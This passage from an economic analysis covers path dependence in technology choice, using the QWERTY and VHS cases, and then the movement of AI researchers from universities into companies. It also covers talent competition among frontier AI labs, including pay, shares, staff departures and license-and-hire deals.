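The General Services Administration, which buys equipment for the U.S. government, announced its own trial in January 1956 and decided within months to keep QWERTY, according to the Library of Congress (2023). Ten typists needed well over 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to type as fast on Dvorak keyboards as they had on QWERTY. They then improved more slowly than ten comparable typists practicing on QWERTY. Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout* reports that Dvorak supporters accuse Liebowitz and Margolis of leaving out facts about Earl Strong, who ran the trial. The trial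 is also limited because all its typists already knew QWERTY. It is good evidence that retraining was a poor investment, but retraining would also be a poor investment if typists were locked in to QWERTY. A trial with beginners would be a better test of the layouts themselves.

Dvorak's layout may still be slightly faster. The economist Neil Kay notes in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) that studies cited by Liebowitz and Margolis put its advantage at 2.3, 5 and 6.2 percent. Kay also concludes that QWERTY was close to the best solution to the jamming problem available in 1873. If he is right, the market didn't pick a bad design by accident, but a good one that outlasted its original purpose, much like FORTRAN.

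The broader objection is about what counts as a failure. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis point out that early events may decide between equally good options, such as driving on the left or the right, in which case nobody loses. In other cases, people choose sensibly with the information they have and later discover that another option would have been better, a result they may regret but could not have avoided. Liebowitz and Margolis see an economic failure only when people knew, or could have known, of a better option and had a practical way to reach it.

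They think such cases are rare because someone can usually profit from preventing them. In an example they take from Arthur, all users have the same tastes. The first user would get 10 points from A but only 4 from B, so they choose A, and everyone after them does the same. But B improves faster with use, and would be worth more than A once it had more than 30 users. If a company owned B and expected many users, it could pay the first few to choose it and recover the money from the rest.

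The video recorder market is a historical example of an early lead that was reversed. Sony introduced its Betamax system in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for about two years. In the summer of 1977, the American company RCA began selling machines with the rival VHS system, which could record for four hours, compared with two for Betamax. VHS was ahead within months, and by mid-1979 it was outselling Betamax in the United States by more than two to one. However, the market was still young, and Sony's lead may have been too small to lock anyone in.

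Laboratory evidence also favors the critics. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran market experiments in 2009 to test whether people would stay with an inferior product, and found no case in which they did, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021). But years of accumulated skill are hard to reproduce in a laboratory, so the experiments are more informative about network effects than about switching costs.

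### The replies

David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, answered that the critics had confused path dependence with inefficiency. A market's outcome can depend on its history even if it ends up with a good technology, so evidence that QWERTY is efficient doesn't refute path dependence. He also argued that the burden of proof should fall on those who believe the market chose the best option, because standard economics gives no reason to expect this where network or learning effects are strong.

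David went further in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* (2000), arguing that Liebowitz and Margolis define serious failure so narrowly that it can hardly exist. If everyone would gain from a change even after paying all the costs of arranging it, rational people would already have made it. David was interested in the cost of the change itself, which a different early choice might have avoided. His example was the year-2000 bug, which forced companies and governments to repair old software that could not handle the new date. He had estimated that this would cost $300 billion. He advised governments to keep options open longer, until people know more about the consequences of a choice, rather than pick winners.

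Arthur gave a narrower reply to Liebowitz and Margolis, explaining in a letter that in the example with A and B, each person's benefit depends only on how many people chose before them. On this reading, early users don't gain when others join later, so the example describes learning effects better than network effects. Arthur had already assumed in his 1983 paper that nobody owned either technology, and he left open what happens when companies compete strategically. The point about ownership therefore limits where his model applies but does not refute it. The model suits a shared programming language better than a product whose owner can cut the price.

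The keyboard evidence doesn't support David's original claim that the industry chose the wrong system, at least if that means a large loss that employers could easily have avoided. He continued to defend the story, but his later argument no longer depends on it. Lock-in is still plausible, but its strength has to be measured case by case.

### Telling lock-in from a better product

Comparing separate markets can help show whether a product won because it was better or because it had an early lead. In Arthur's model, two groups that have no contact can end up with different technologies, whereas a clearly better product should win in both. VHS beat Betamax in the United States, Europe and Japan, which suggests that buyers preferred it. This evidence is weaker if the markets influenced each other, for example through exports. The test is particularly hard to apply to AI developers because they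 use many of the same tutorials and libraries all over the world.

Researchers can also compare the technologies directly, provided people get equal practice with each. This can show which technology to use now, but the common one may be better only because engineers have spent years improving it. Arthur suggested that steam cars might have matched gasoline cars if they had received as much attention after the 1890s. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that nobody can check this, because it depends on inventions that nobody made.

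Making it easier to switch can also show why people stay with a product. Once someone offers a converter or a compatible version, many people should leave if the difficulty of switching was holding them back, but few will if they like what they have. Computer users can change their keyboard layout with a software setting, yet very few have moved to Dvorak, which shows that the price of new machines is not what keeps them on QWERTY. Habit may still keep them there, because they would have to relearn how to type.

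Beginners have no such habits, so their choices reveal more. If beginners who work alone pick the newer tool, while those who join a team pick the established one, network effects are the likely reason. If both groups pick the established tool even though good tutorials exist for each, that tool is probably better.

Historians can look for the moment when the paths divided. David's test is whether several workable options existed, each would have lasted once chosen, and the choice between them had little to do with the consequences that matter today. *Hidden in plain sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) lists further criteria, including that the initial conditions still matter after a very long time. To show that the choice was also a mistake, a historian would need evidence that people at the time knew of a better option and could have afforded it.

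Finally, lock-in should make people slower to switch to a better rival. But OpenAI's share of business use fell quickly in Menlo Ventures' surveys, so business customers are probably not strongly locked in to one company's models. The developers who build those models may find it much harder to switch frameworks and chips.

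## From universities to companies

Most developers of frontier models first learned to do research at a university, and a growing share of AI researchers leave for a company. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) followed 42,000 AI researchers in the United States by linking their scientific papers to confidential payroll records. The share working in industry rose from 48 percent in 2001 to 68 percent in 2019. The study counts every employer other than a university or college as industry, even a hospital, so not all of these people were building AI products. But researchers under 30 who left a university went mostly to technical-services and information companies, the categories that contain the big technology firms.

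### From doctoral student to employee

The route into an AI company usually begins with a doctorate. A student joins a professor's research group for several years and learns to design experiments by working beside more experienced people, which is also how tacit knowledge spreads inside a company. According to Stanford HAI, ten universities, led by Georgia Tech and MIT, awarded a fifth of American doctorates in AI-related software fields in 2024, or about 1,180 of roughly 6,000.

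Companies find many of these students through conferences, where computer scientists publish much of their best work. People who publish at AI conferences are more likely to end up at a big technology company, but they may have wanted such a job all along. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) tested whether publishing itself helps people get these jobs. They used data from ICLR, a leading AI conference that publishes referees' scores for both accepted and rejected papers. Whether a paper with middling scores gets in can depend on the editor, so they compared accepted authors with rejected authors who had similar careers and whose papers had similar scores.

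Acceptance raised an author's chance of moving to one of six big companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft) by 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. The effect was largest for students and postdocs (researchers in temporary jobs after a doctorate). Acceptance also made them 10 points more likely to join one of the conference's sponsors within three years. Luck clearly plays a part in which papers are accepted, although the editors may also have seen merits that the scores missed. In 2014, NeurIPS, another leading conference, had a second group of editors review some papers, and they rejected about 60 percent of those that the first group had accepted.

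Many students have already worked for a company as interns. Over a few months, they use its computers and get to know possible colleagues, while the company sees how they work. This probably makes a later job at the same company more likely, but career data often leave out internships. For example, Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, inferred careers from the employers that researchers listed on their papers, and filtered out short stays such as internships.

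In 2004, only 21 percent of new AI PhDs in North America took a first job in industry. The table gives later figures for the United States and Canada. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (Zhao, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) quotes the 2011 and 2022 figures from Stanford HAI's index, and the index's 2026 edition adds the 2024 figures. The remaining graduates went into government, worked for themselves, had no job or gave another answer.

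| Year of doctorate | First job in industry | First job in academia |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 40.9% | 41.6% |
| 2022 | 70.7% | 20.0% |
| 2024 | 62.8% | 31.6% |

The shift toward industry has partly reversed. Stanford HAI says in its summary that industry's share of graduates stayed flat after 2022, but its own figures show that the share fell. The number going to industry barely changed, from 280 in 2022 to 288 in 2024, while the number taking academic jobs rose from 79 to 145. These numbers are small, and two years is too short to establish a trend. A first academic job may also be temporary, and some of these graduates will move to companies when it ends.

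Looking at people three years after their doctorate avoids some of that problem. Miserocchi and colleagues found that among computer scientists worldwide who finished in 2005, 26 percent were on the tenure track, the path to a permanent professorship, and 5 percent were at one of the six big companies. For those who finished in 2020, the figures were 15 and 11 percent. The change was slightly larger among graduates of the top 50 departments, so the companies weren't just hiring people universities didn't want.

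### Pay, computing power and data

The pay gap is largest at the top. To be among the best-paid 1 percent of AI researchers in industry, a person had to earn about $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, both in 2015 dollars. In universities, the same threshold rose only from $301,000 to $392,000. These figures, from Akcigit and colleagues, exclude unexercised stock options, so the real gap is probably wider. AI researchers who moved to industry ended up earning 63 percent more than similar researchers who moved between universities. For scientists in general, the difference was 23 percent.

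As pay rose, the share of academic AI researchers under 40 who moved to industry each year grew from about 4.4 percent in 2010 to 6.6 percent in 2021. After 2017, the yearly rate of moves to large, long-established firms rose from 2.6 to 3.8 percent of young researchers, while the rate of moves to smaller or younger firms stayed flat. Akcigit and colleagues connect this with the transformer, a model design that Google researchers published in 2017. Transformers work better with more data and compute, and large firms already had both. The timing fits this explanation but doesn't prove that the transformer was the cause.

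Compute attracts researchers because some questions are hard to study without it. Studying how a model's abilities change with size requires training large models, which few universities can afford. In 2021, image-recognition models from industry were on average 29 times as large as those from universities. Companies built 11 percent of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96 percent in 2021.

If academics move to industry for compute, those in fields that need more of it should move more often. Jurowetzki and colleagues tested this for deep learning, the training of large neural networks on which today's language models depend. They estimated each academic's yearly chance of moving to industry and found that deep learning researchers moved at a rate about 76 percent higher than other AI researchers of the same gender and seniority. The difference shrank to about 19 percent when they also controlled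 for how much researchers published, how often others cited them and whom they worked with. Much of the original difference may therefore come from companies hiring the most cited deep learning researchers.

Data are harder to move than people. A company with a search engine or a messaging service collects enormous amounts of data from its users. In 2020, people sent roughly 100 billion messages a day on WhatsApp alone. Privacy rules often prevent a company from handing such data to a university, so a researcher who wants to study them may have to join the company. According to Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry*, companies have the advantage in data as well as in compute and skilled people.

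It is not clear how much each attraction matters. Akcigit and colleagues had data on what researchers earn but not on how much compute they can use, while Jurowetzki and colleagues had no salary data. The attractions also tend to occur together, since the companies with the most chips can usually pay the most.

### The departure of professors

Professors leave for many of the same reasons. In 2013, Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and two of his students joined Google after it bought their start-up. Two years later, according to Inside Higher Ed, Uber hired 40 people from a robotics center at Carnegie Mellon University, including the center's director, to build self-driving cars in Pittsburgh. Uber offered to double salaries and paid bonuses of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

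Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, used LinkedIn profiles to identify 211 tenured or tenure-track AI professors at North American universities who went to companies between 2004 and 2018. Of these, 149 took jobs and 62 founded AI start-ups. Departures rose from one in 2004 to 40 a year in 2017 and 2018. Google, including DeepMind, hired 22, Amazon 16 and Microsoft 12. Those who left were often prominent. At the universities that lost someone, departing professors accounted for about 5 percent of all citations to their AI faculty in the early years and almost 19 percent in 2018.

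A professor can also work for a company without giving up a university post. Of the 211 professors Gofman and Jin counted, 70 did so. Among AI academics in general, payroll records show that the share with a second job rose from 9.9 percent in 2001–2016 to 11.5 percent in 2017–2021, and these records omit most consulting. Professors with both jobs can bring new research problems and data back to the university, but they have less time for students.

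More recent evidence consists largely of individual cases. Jewish World Review reported in 2026 that three economists had joined AI companies, Chad Jones and Anton Korinek at Anthropic and Alexander Imas at Google. All three were on leave from their universities. So the companies now recruit professors who study the effects of AI as well as those who build it, but these cases are too few to show whether the overall rate of professors moving to companies is still rising.

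### The effect on students

When a professor leaves, students lose an advanced course, a possible supervisor, and someone who knows which research ideas have already failed. To measure one possible effect, Gofman and Jin counted the AI start-ups that students later founded. Their main sample covers 84 universities and 504 founders who graduated between 2010 and 2018.

For each university and graduation year, they calculated the average share of AI professors who had left per year over the previous six years, and then estimated an equation of this form:

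ln(1 + number of AI founders) = university effect + year effect + β × share of professors leaving + φ × department's rank + error

The university effect removes lasting differences between universities, such as Stanford's location in Silicon Valley, so the equation compares each university with itself at other times. The year effect removes changes that affect every university, such as a boom in AI investment. The equation then tests whether a university produced fewer founders than usual after losing more professors than usual.

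Fewer students founded start-ups when the professors who left had tenure. For these professors, β was about −2.6. An increase of 2 percentage points in the share leaving, which is a typical variation in the data, therefore changes the result by −2.6 × 0.02, or about −0.05. Gofman and Jin read this as a 5 percent fall in the number of founders. A typical increase in tenured departures four to six years before graduation was also associated with 20 percent less early funding for the students who did found start-ups, or $1.66 million less for an average start-up. Departures of professors without tenure had no measurable effect. Some of them may have left because they were about to be refused tenure.

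Some other event, such as a local recession, could have both driven professors away and discouraged start-ups. To test this, Gofman and Jin repeated the analysis for start-ups in other areas of information technology, which a recession should also have hurt. AI departures had no measurable effect on them. In addition, 87 percent of the AI founders set up their companies in a different city from their university, which makes a local recession a less likely explanation.

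The timing of the departures also suggests that lost teaching explains the effect. Departures four to six years before students graduated, when most had not yet enrolled, had a stronger effect than departures one to three years before, when many had already had a chance to learn from the professor. The effect was strongest for professors of deep learning and for top-10 departments. It was clear among founders with master's degrees or doctorates but not among those with only a bachelor's degree. One would expect this if the students were missing advanced knowledge.

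After the professors left, the affected universities enrolled no fewer winners of prestigious AI fellowships than before, at least among doctoral students, which suggests that the best students didn't go elsewhere. If fewer students started companies because their former professors had hired them, students should have founded fewer start-ups when their professors' new companies raised more money, but they didn't.

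The evidence for a causal effect is good but not experimental. The comparison with other start-ups can't rule out a different cause that affected only AI. For example, a company that hires a department's AI professors may also start to recruit its AI students, and a student with a good job offer has less reason to found a company. Gofman and Jin reply that recruiters wouldn't need four to six years to discover a department, especially a famous one. The estimate also relies on small numbers, since an average university produced only two AI founders every three years. Most of the start-ups worked in areas such as retail or cancer detection, so the study provides little evidence about how many new frontier labs the departures prevented.

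### How large the outflow is

Jurowetzki and colleagues collected 786,118 AI papers from 2000 to 2020 and traced the careers of about 60,700 researchers whose papers spanned at least five years. About 89 percent stayed in academia for their whole observed career, and 8 percent moved from academia to industry. More researchers moved from universities to companies than the other way, and the gap was growing, but moves between universities were still the most common.

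Elite universities lost the most to companies. At the five leading institutions in the Nature Index, a ranking based on research in the natural sciences, a quarter of all moves by AI researchers were to industry. Google was often the largest destination.

This method probably undercounts moves to companies, because a researcher who stops publishing disappears from the data. Akcigit and colleagues used payroll records, which don't have this problem, and found that three years after moving to industry, researchers were publishing 64 percent fewer papers and obtaining more than six times as many patents, relative to those who changed universities. About 70 percent of those who left were still in industry five years later, and the rest had returned to a university or dropped out of the records.

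The fall in publishing affects people who never change jobs, because anyone can learn from a published paper. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that moves to the six big companies cost the public about 1,050 AI papers and 1,980 other computer science papers a year. They treat this estimate with caution, because researchers hoping for a company job may publish unusually often beforehand, which would make the later fall look too large. The loss is uneven, since the people who moved produced a larger number of highly cited AI papers afterward, but fewer in the rest of computer science.

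A shortage of AI teachers may result from a lack of university posts as well as from departures. According to Inside Higher Ed, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, concluded that AI experts still wanted academic careers but that universities had not created posts as fast as student demand grew. The rise in academic first jobs after 2022 fits this view. If this view is right, money for new professorships would help even if universities never match company salaries.

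*Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) found that universities remain the largest source of AI preprints, the papers that researchers post online before formal review. It also found that universities and companies write fewer papers together than they would if authors chose partners at random. Much academic AI research therefore takes place apart from the companies that build the largest models.

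### Company money and open models

Companies also support the universities they recruit from. Google, Meta, Nvidia and Qualcomm have paid for fellowships for doctoral students, and many companies fund particular research projects. Some of the students will later work for the company that funded them, but others will teach.

Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, used the acknowledgments in about 49,800 papers from ten leading conferences to measure project funding. Companies funded 4 percent of the papers in 2016, 11 percent in 2020 and 9 percent in 2022, the last year in the data. Between 2018 and 2022, 12 percent of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 percent of those with public or other noncompany funding and 2 percent of those with none.

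Companies may choose to fund groups that are already successful, so the citations don't prove that company money makes research better. The fall after 2020 doesn't mean that companies lost interest in AI research, because they may have published more on their own websites, and authors don't always acknowledge their funders. Even at these conferences, public bodies and nonprofits supported about half of all papers, far more than companies did.

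Open-weight models help in a different way. A university group can download a model that cost millions of dollars to train, examine its internal workings and adapt it to a new task, often on a few chips. Many people are doing similar work. Stanford HAI reports that uploads to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, have tripled since 2023. But some research requires more than the model. To find out how the training data shaped a model's behavior, researchers also need the data, and often enough compute to retrain the model without some of it. Few developers release their training data, and developers can stop releasing models whenever they like.

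### Public computing programs

Governments can also give researchers access to computers. Canada has done so for years through a national network, but requests for graphics chips, the kind most used for AI, grew 25-fold in the decade after 2013. The network could meet only about 20 percent of them. In the United States, the National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024, which had supported several hundred projects by 2025. Part of its computing comes from companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft, so it reduces universities' costs more than it reduces their dependence on those companies.

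Europe has built larger machines. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100. Germany's JUPITER has about 24,000, which researchers in many sciences share. At the end of 2025, OpenAI alone was using more than 70 times as much compute as JUPITER has.

Public supercomputers are still powerful enough to train large language models. In September 2025, the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL, together with the national supercomputing center, released Apertus, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens using a public supercomputer. They published the training code and documented the data, which most companies don't do. Apertus did not match the best commercial models of the time, but researchers could study its whole training process, and its developers gained experience of a large training run outside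 a company.

*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) argues that universities cannot compete with frontier AI companies and should concentrate on judging research, checking whether others can reproduce it and acting as a counterweight to private interests. This would take much less compute than training a frontier model. But universities would still need access to the companies' models and enough people who understand how they are built, many of whom now work for the companies.

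## How companies compete for experienced researchers

Few people have trained a frontier model, and a company can hire them from a rival much faster than it can train its own researchers to do it. Recruiting has therefore become a large part of the business. SignalFire (2026), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through online profiles, reports that recruiting and personnel staff make up 9.2 percent of the workforce at six AI labs, a higher share than at the large, established technology companies.

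A company that hires a researcher from a rival mostly gets tacit knowledge, such as judgment about which ideas to pursue and experience of running enormous experiments, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). The law protects the rival's code and other trade secrets, but these can be hard to separate from the researcher's experience, since even knowing that an experiment failed can be valuable to a competitor.

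A well-known researcher also attracts others. John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He left for Anthropic in June 2026, and two of his AlphaFold colleagues soon followed, according to Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026).

### Salaries and Meta's recruiting drive

In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to catch up with the leading labs by hiring their staff. It paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, often personally made offers to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple, according to *Anthropic's quiet edge in the AI talent war* (OODA Loop).

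Press reports put some of Meta's signing bonuses at $100 million. Burleigh (2025) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg's $100 million* that at least seven people moved to Meta from OpenAI. One of them, Lucas Beyer, denied that he and the two colleagues who moved with him had received such a bonus. The figure may describe a few of the largest packages, paid over several years, rather than a typical offer.

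Pay was already high before Meta's hiring drive. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) reports that some top researchers at OpenAI could earn more than $10 million a year. OpenAI reportedly offered bonuses of more than $2 million and at least $20 million in extra shares to keep people from joining a start-up founded by Ilya Sutskever, its former chief scientist.

Anthropic refused to match Meta's offers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company assigns each recruit a level and doesn't negotiate it, because two equally skilled people should earn the same. He also said that many employees had turned Meta down. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that none of his company's best people had accepted. Both men had an interest in making these claims, and neither could know about offers that their employees didn't disclose.

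A year later, Meta had made progress. In August 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Meta's best model above the strongest one Google had released, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). The new staff may well have helped, but Meta was also spending heavily on computing power, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from hiring.

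### Shares before a stock-market listing

AI companies also pay their staff in shares. These usually vest over several years, so employees receive them in installments and lose the rest if they leave. A rival has to make up for the shares a recruit would lose. Kahn (2026) reports in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts* that Google has given some DeepMind researchers stock that vests faster than usual. Faster vesting makes the pay more attractive, but it also means the shares give researchers a reason to stay for less time.

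Shares in a young company can rise much further than Google's, since Google is already one of the most valuable companies in the world. Burleigh put Anthropic's value at $61.5 billion in August 2025. Its shares began trading on November 19, 2026, at $111.50, 34 percent above the offer price, and the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). That is more than 30 times the earlier value. Each share gained less than that because Anthropic had sold new shares to investors in the meantime.

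Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held $232 billion in shares (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That averages about $44 million each, but most employees probably held much less, because early employees received their shares at far lower prices.

Now that Anthropic is listed on the stock market, new recruits get shares at the market price, which leaves less room for a very large gain. *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* (Dina, 2026) reports that existing staff could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day of trading. Employees who have become rich can more easily afford to leave. OpenAI can still offer shares before a listing, but its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August 2026 that it would list in 2027 or sooner, according to *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner,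 its CFO says* (Dina, 2026).

### Compute, publication and mission

Researchers are attracted by more than money. Zuckerberg said in July 2025 that the researchers he was recruiting wanted as few people as possible reporting to them and as many chips as possible. But researchers don't always move to the lab with more compute. Google DeepMind was using more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025, yet it lost people to Anthropic. Researchers care about how many chips their own project will get, and a manager can later take those chips away. A DeepMind engineer told Nolan that when something is going badly, Google tends to reorganize and reallocate its compute.

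Researchers who want a reputation outside their company, or who may want to return to a university, value the freedom to publish. In a 2004 study, the economist Scott Stern compared job offers made to the same biologists and found that employers who let their scientists publish paid about a quarter less. If AI researchers have similar preferences, a company that restricts publication will have to pay more to keep them.

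DeepMind has made it harder for its researchers to publish work that could help competitors or expose weaknesses in Google's products. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that papers now had to pass a tougher internal review and that DeepMind was holding back some sensitive papers on generative AI for six months. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing research.

Tom Hurd, the founder of the British data company Zeki Data, told Nolan that DeepMind's losses coincided with the new rules. But Meta's recruiting drive began only months later, so it's unclear from the timing which mattered more. OpenAI and Anthropic also keep much of their work on language models secret, so people who left for those companies probably weren't looking for more freedom to publish. The rules may still have removed a reason to stay. One former DeepMind engineer said people who joined before 2023 had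 expected to work in a research lab and then had to build products for Google.

Some researchers choose a lab for its mission, including its approach to safety. Amodei doubted that Meta's money would attract the people who cared most about its goals. Anthropic also gives its staff a small formal say. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) provides for a class of employee shares that carry votes on a few matters but no right to money.

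It is hard to separate belief in a company's mission from belief in its prospects. Anthropic employees who turned down offers from Meta in 2025 may have stayed because they believed in its mission, but they also kept shares that became far more valuable the following year.

### Movement between the labs

In August 2026, Zeki tried to measure these moves by using public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies, leaving out managers, executives, interns and nontechnical staff. The table shows how many people joined each company for every person who left. The growth rates are yearly averages since 2022 for the same kinds of jobs.

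| Company | Arrivals per departure | Period | Yearly staff growth since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | about 12 | second quarter of 2023 | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 | third quarter of 2026 | 27% |
| Meta | 3 | 2025 | not given |
| OpenAI | 5.7 | 2025 | 97% |
| Anthropic | 22 | 2025 | 152% |

DeepMind was therefore still growing in 2026, but it had to replace many more people than before. The figures for its rivals are a year older, so the comparison is only approximate.

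The ratio also depends on how fast a company is growing. Since growth equals arrivals minus departures,

arrivals ÷ departures = 1 + growth ÷ departures

Suppose two companies each have 100 researchers and lose 10 in a year. The first grows by 10 people, so it must hire 20, or 2 for each departure. The second grows by 150, so it must hire 160, or 16 for each departure, even though it is no better at keeping people.

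The same equation gives a rough estimate of departures. With a ratio of 22 and growth of 152 percent, Anthropic would lose about seven people a year (152 ÷ 21) for every 100 it had at the start. OpenAI would lose about 21 (97 ÷ 4.7). These estimates combine average growth since 2022 with ratios for 2025, so they could be well off. But the gap is large enough to suggest that faster growth explains only part of Anthropic's advantage. Anthropic may also lose fewer people because so many of its employees are new and would give up most of their shares if they left within a year.

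Of the people who left DeepMind in the 12 months before Zeki's analysis, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. So about 60 percent of them stayed within a small group of frontier labs, which did little to spread their experience more widely. Some of the others founded or joined start-ups.

DeepMind's position has weakened most in its home region of Europe, the Middle East and Africa, where its share of the research and engineering hires that Zeki tracked fell from 49 percent in 2022–23 to 18.6 percent in 2025–26. An early lead in hiring can evidently disappear within a few years, even though top researchers attract others.

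Zeki also reports a net loss of specialists in language models and related systems, who made up 19.2 percent of the people leaving DeepMind and 15.6 percent of those joining. These percentages describe a change in the mix of staff, but the number of specialists may not have fallen. If two people joined for each one who left, about 31 specialists joined and 19 left for every 100 departures.

Thirteen of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors have left DeepMind since it appeared in 2021. That is about 11 percent a year, not far above the 9 percent SignalFire found for engineers at large American technology companies. But the authors include some of DeepMind's best-known scientists, so the loss may matter more than the rate suggests.

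Earlier figures from SignalFire (2025) also favored Anthropic. Among people hired at least two years earlier, 80 percent at Anthropic were still there at the end of their second year, compared with 78 percent at DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and nearly 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse.

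DeepMind could keep most of its recruits and still lose far more people to Anthropic than it gains, because the retention figure covers only people's first two years and many of those who left may have worked there longer. Company size may also affect the ratio. If SignalFire only counted moves, a lab with three times as many engineers as its rival would lose three people to it for each one it gained, even if both were equally attractive. But size alone is unlikely to explain a ratio of 11 to 1.

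Both sets of figures have gaps. SignalFire's retention rates rely on LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and may be slow to update. Its figure for Meta covers the whole company because Meta's AI staff have no separate LinkedIn page. SignalFire left xAI and DeepSeek out of the 2025 comparison because they were too new. Few people in China use LinkedIn, so LinkedIn data are of little use for studying Chinese labs. Zeki may miss people without a public profile, and it excludes executives, who may include some of the people rivals most want to hire.

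SignalFire also invests in AI start-ups and uses its career data to help them recruit, so it benefits from publicity for the data. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) adds that retention is hard to judge at companies as young as OpenAI and Anthropic. The article reports that two engineers joined Meta in the previous year for each one who left. Zeki's ratio for Meta in 2025 was 3 to 1, but that ratio covers a narrower group of jobs.

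### The departures of June 2026

On June 18, 2026, Noam Shazeer, who helped lead the development of Google's Gemini models, announced that he was moving to OpenAI. The next day, John Jumper announced that he was moving to Anthropic after nearly nine years at DeepMind (Singh, 2026, *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic*).

Neither publicly explained why he was leaving. Kahn, a journalist who had interviewed Jumper several times, thought money was an unlikely reason because both were already well paid. He suspected that Jumper saw better scientific opportunities at Anthropic. Current and former DeepMind employees gave Nolan several reasons for the wider departures, including generous offers, frustration at falling behind and a rush to join labs before they went public. A Google spokesperson said people regularly move between technology companies.

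Google's shares fell more than 5 percent the following Monday. Kahn attributes the fall to the two departures, but stock markets around the world were falling at about the same time, so the fall is a poor measure of the two men's value to the company.

The departures also came after Google had begun to fall behind. Its best models often ranked outside the top five on public leaderboards, and it was releasing new ones more slowly than Anthropic, according to Kahn. Researchers may have left because they thought another lab was more likely to succeed, and their leaving could make it harder for Google to recover. A list of famous departures therefore can't show how much any of them slowed Google down.

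### License-and-hire deals

When the researchers a company wants have already founded a start-up, the company may make a license-and-hire deal, in which it pays to license the start-up's technology and hires its key staff but doesn't buy the firm.

Google rehired Noam Shazeer through a licensing deal. He had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, and he later helped build LaMDA, an early Google chatbot. He left in 2021, frustrated that Google was slow to turn the chatbot into a product, and founded Character.AI with his colleague Daniel De Freitas. In August 2024, Google licensed Character.AI's technology for a reported $2.7 billion. Shazeer and De Freitas returned to Google with several other researchers, according to Neowin's *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer is leaving for OpenAI* (2026).

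Google's license to Character.AI's technology was nonexclusive, so Character.AI could keep using it. The company continued to run its chatbot service but planned to rely more on other developers' models. Its investors got a return they would not have had if the founders had simply resigned. Google got the researchers it wanted without taking over the rest of the company.

Despite the payment, Shazeer left Google again after 22 months. Kahn presumes that any period he had to stay to collect the full amount had ended. Google keeps the license and whatever he contributed to Gemini, but OpenAI can now draw on his experience.

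Other large companies have made similar deals. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection, including its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, and paid a reported $650 million, mostly to license its technology. A few months later, Amazon licensed technology from Adept and hired many of its staff. In July 2025, Google agreed to pay about $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, which made a tool for programmers, and to hire its chief executive and some of its researchers. Cognition, a rival of Windsurf, bought the rest of the company within days.

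Companies are still hiring whole teams this way. In June 2026, Nvidia hired the team behind Essential AI, including Ashish Vaswani, another author of the transformer paper. Axios calls this an "acqui-hire", a broader term for taking over a company's staff, but mentions no license.

In the United States, merger rules require a company to report a large purchase of shares or assets before completing it, but hiring people doesn't count as such a purchase, and a nonexclusive license usually doesn't either. This gives a company a reason to license another company's technology and hire its researchers instead of buying the whole business, especially if it needs the researchers quickly and a merger review might take months.

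European authorities have examined whether these deals are mergers, whatever their form. In September 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as a merger because Microsoft had acquired both the team and its know-how. It cleared the deal because Inflection had not been a strong competitor. Germany's Federal Cartel Office also considered the deal a merger but found that it could not review it because Inflection did too little business in Germany. The European Commission dropped the matter after the European Union's highest court limited the Commission's power to examine mergers at the request of national authorities.

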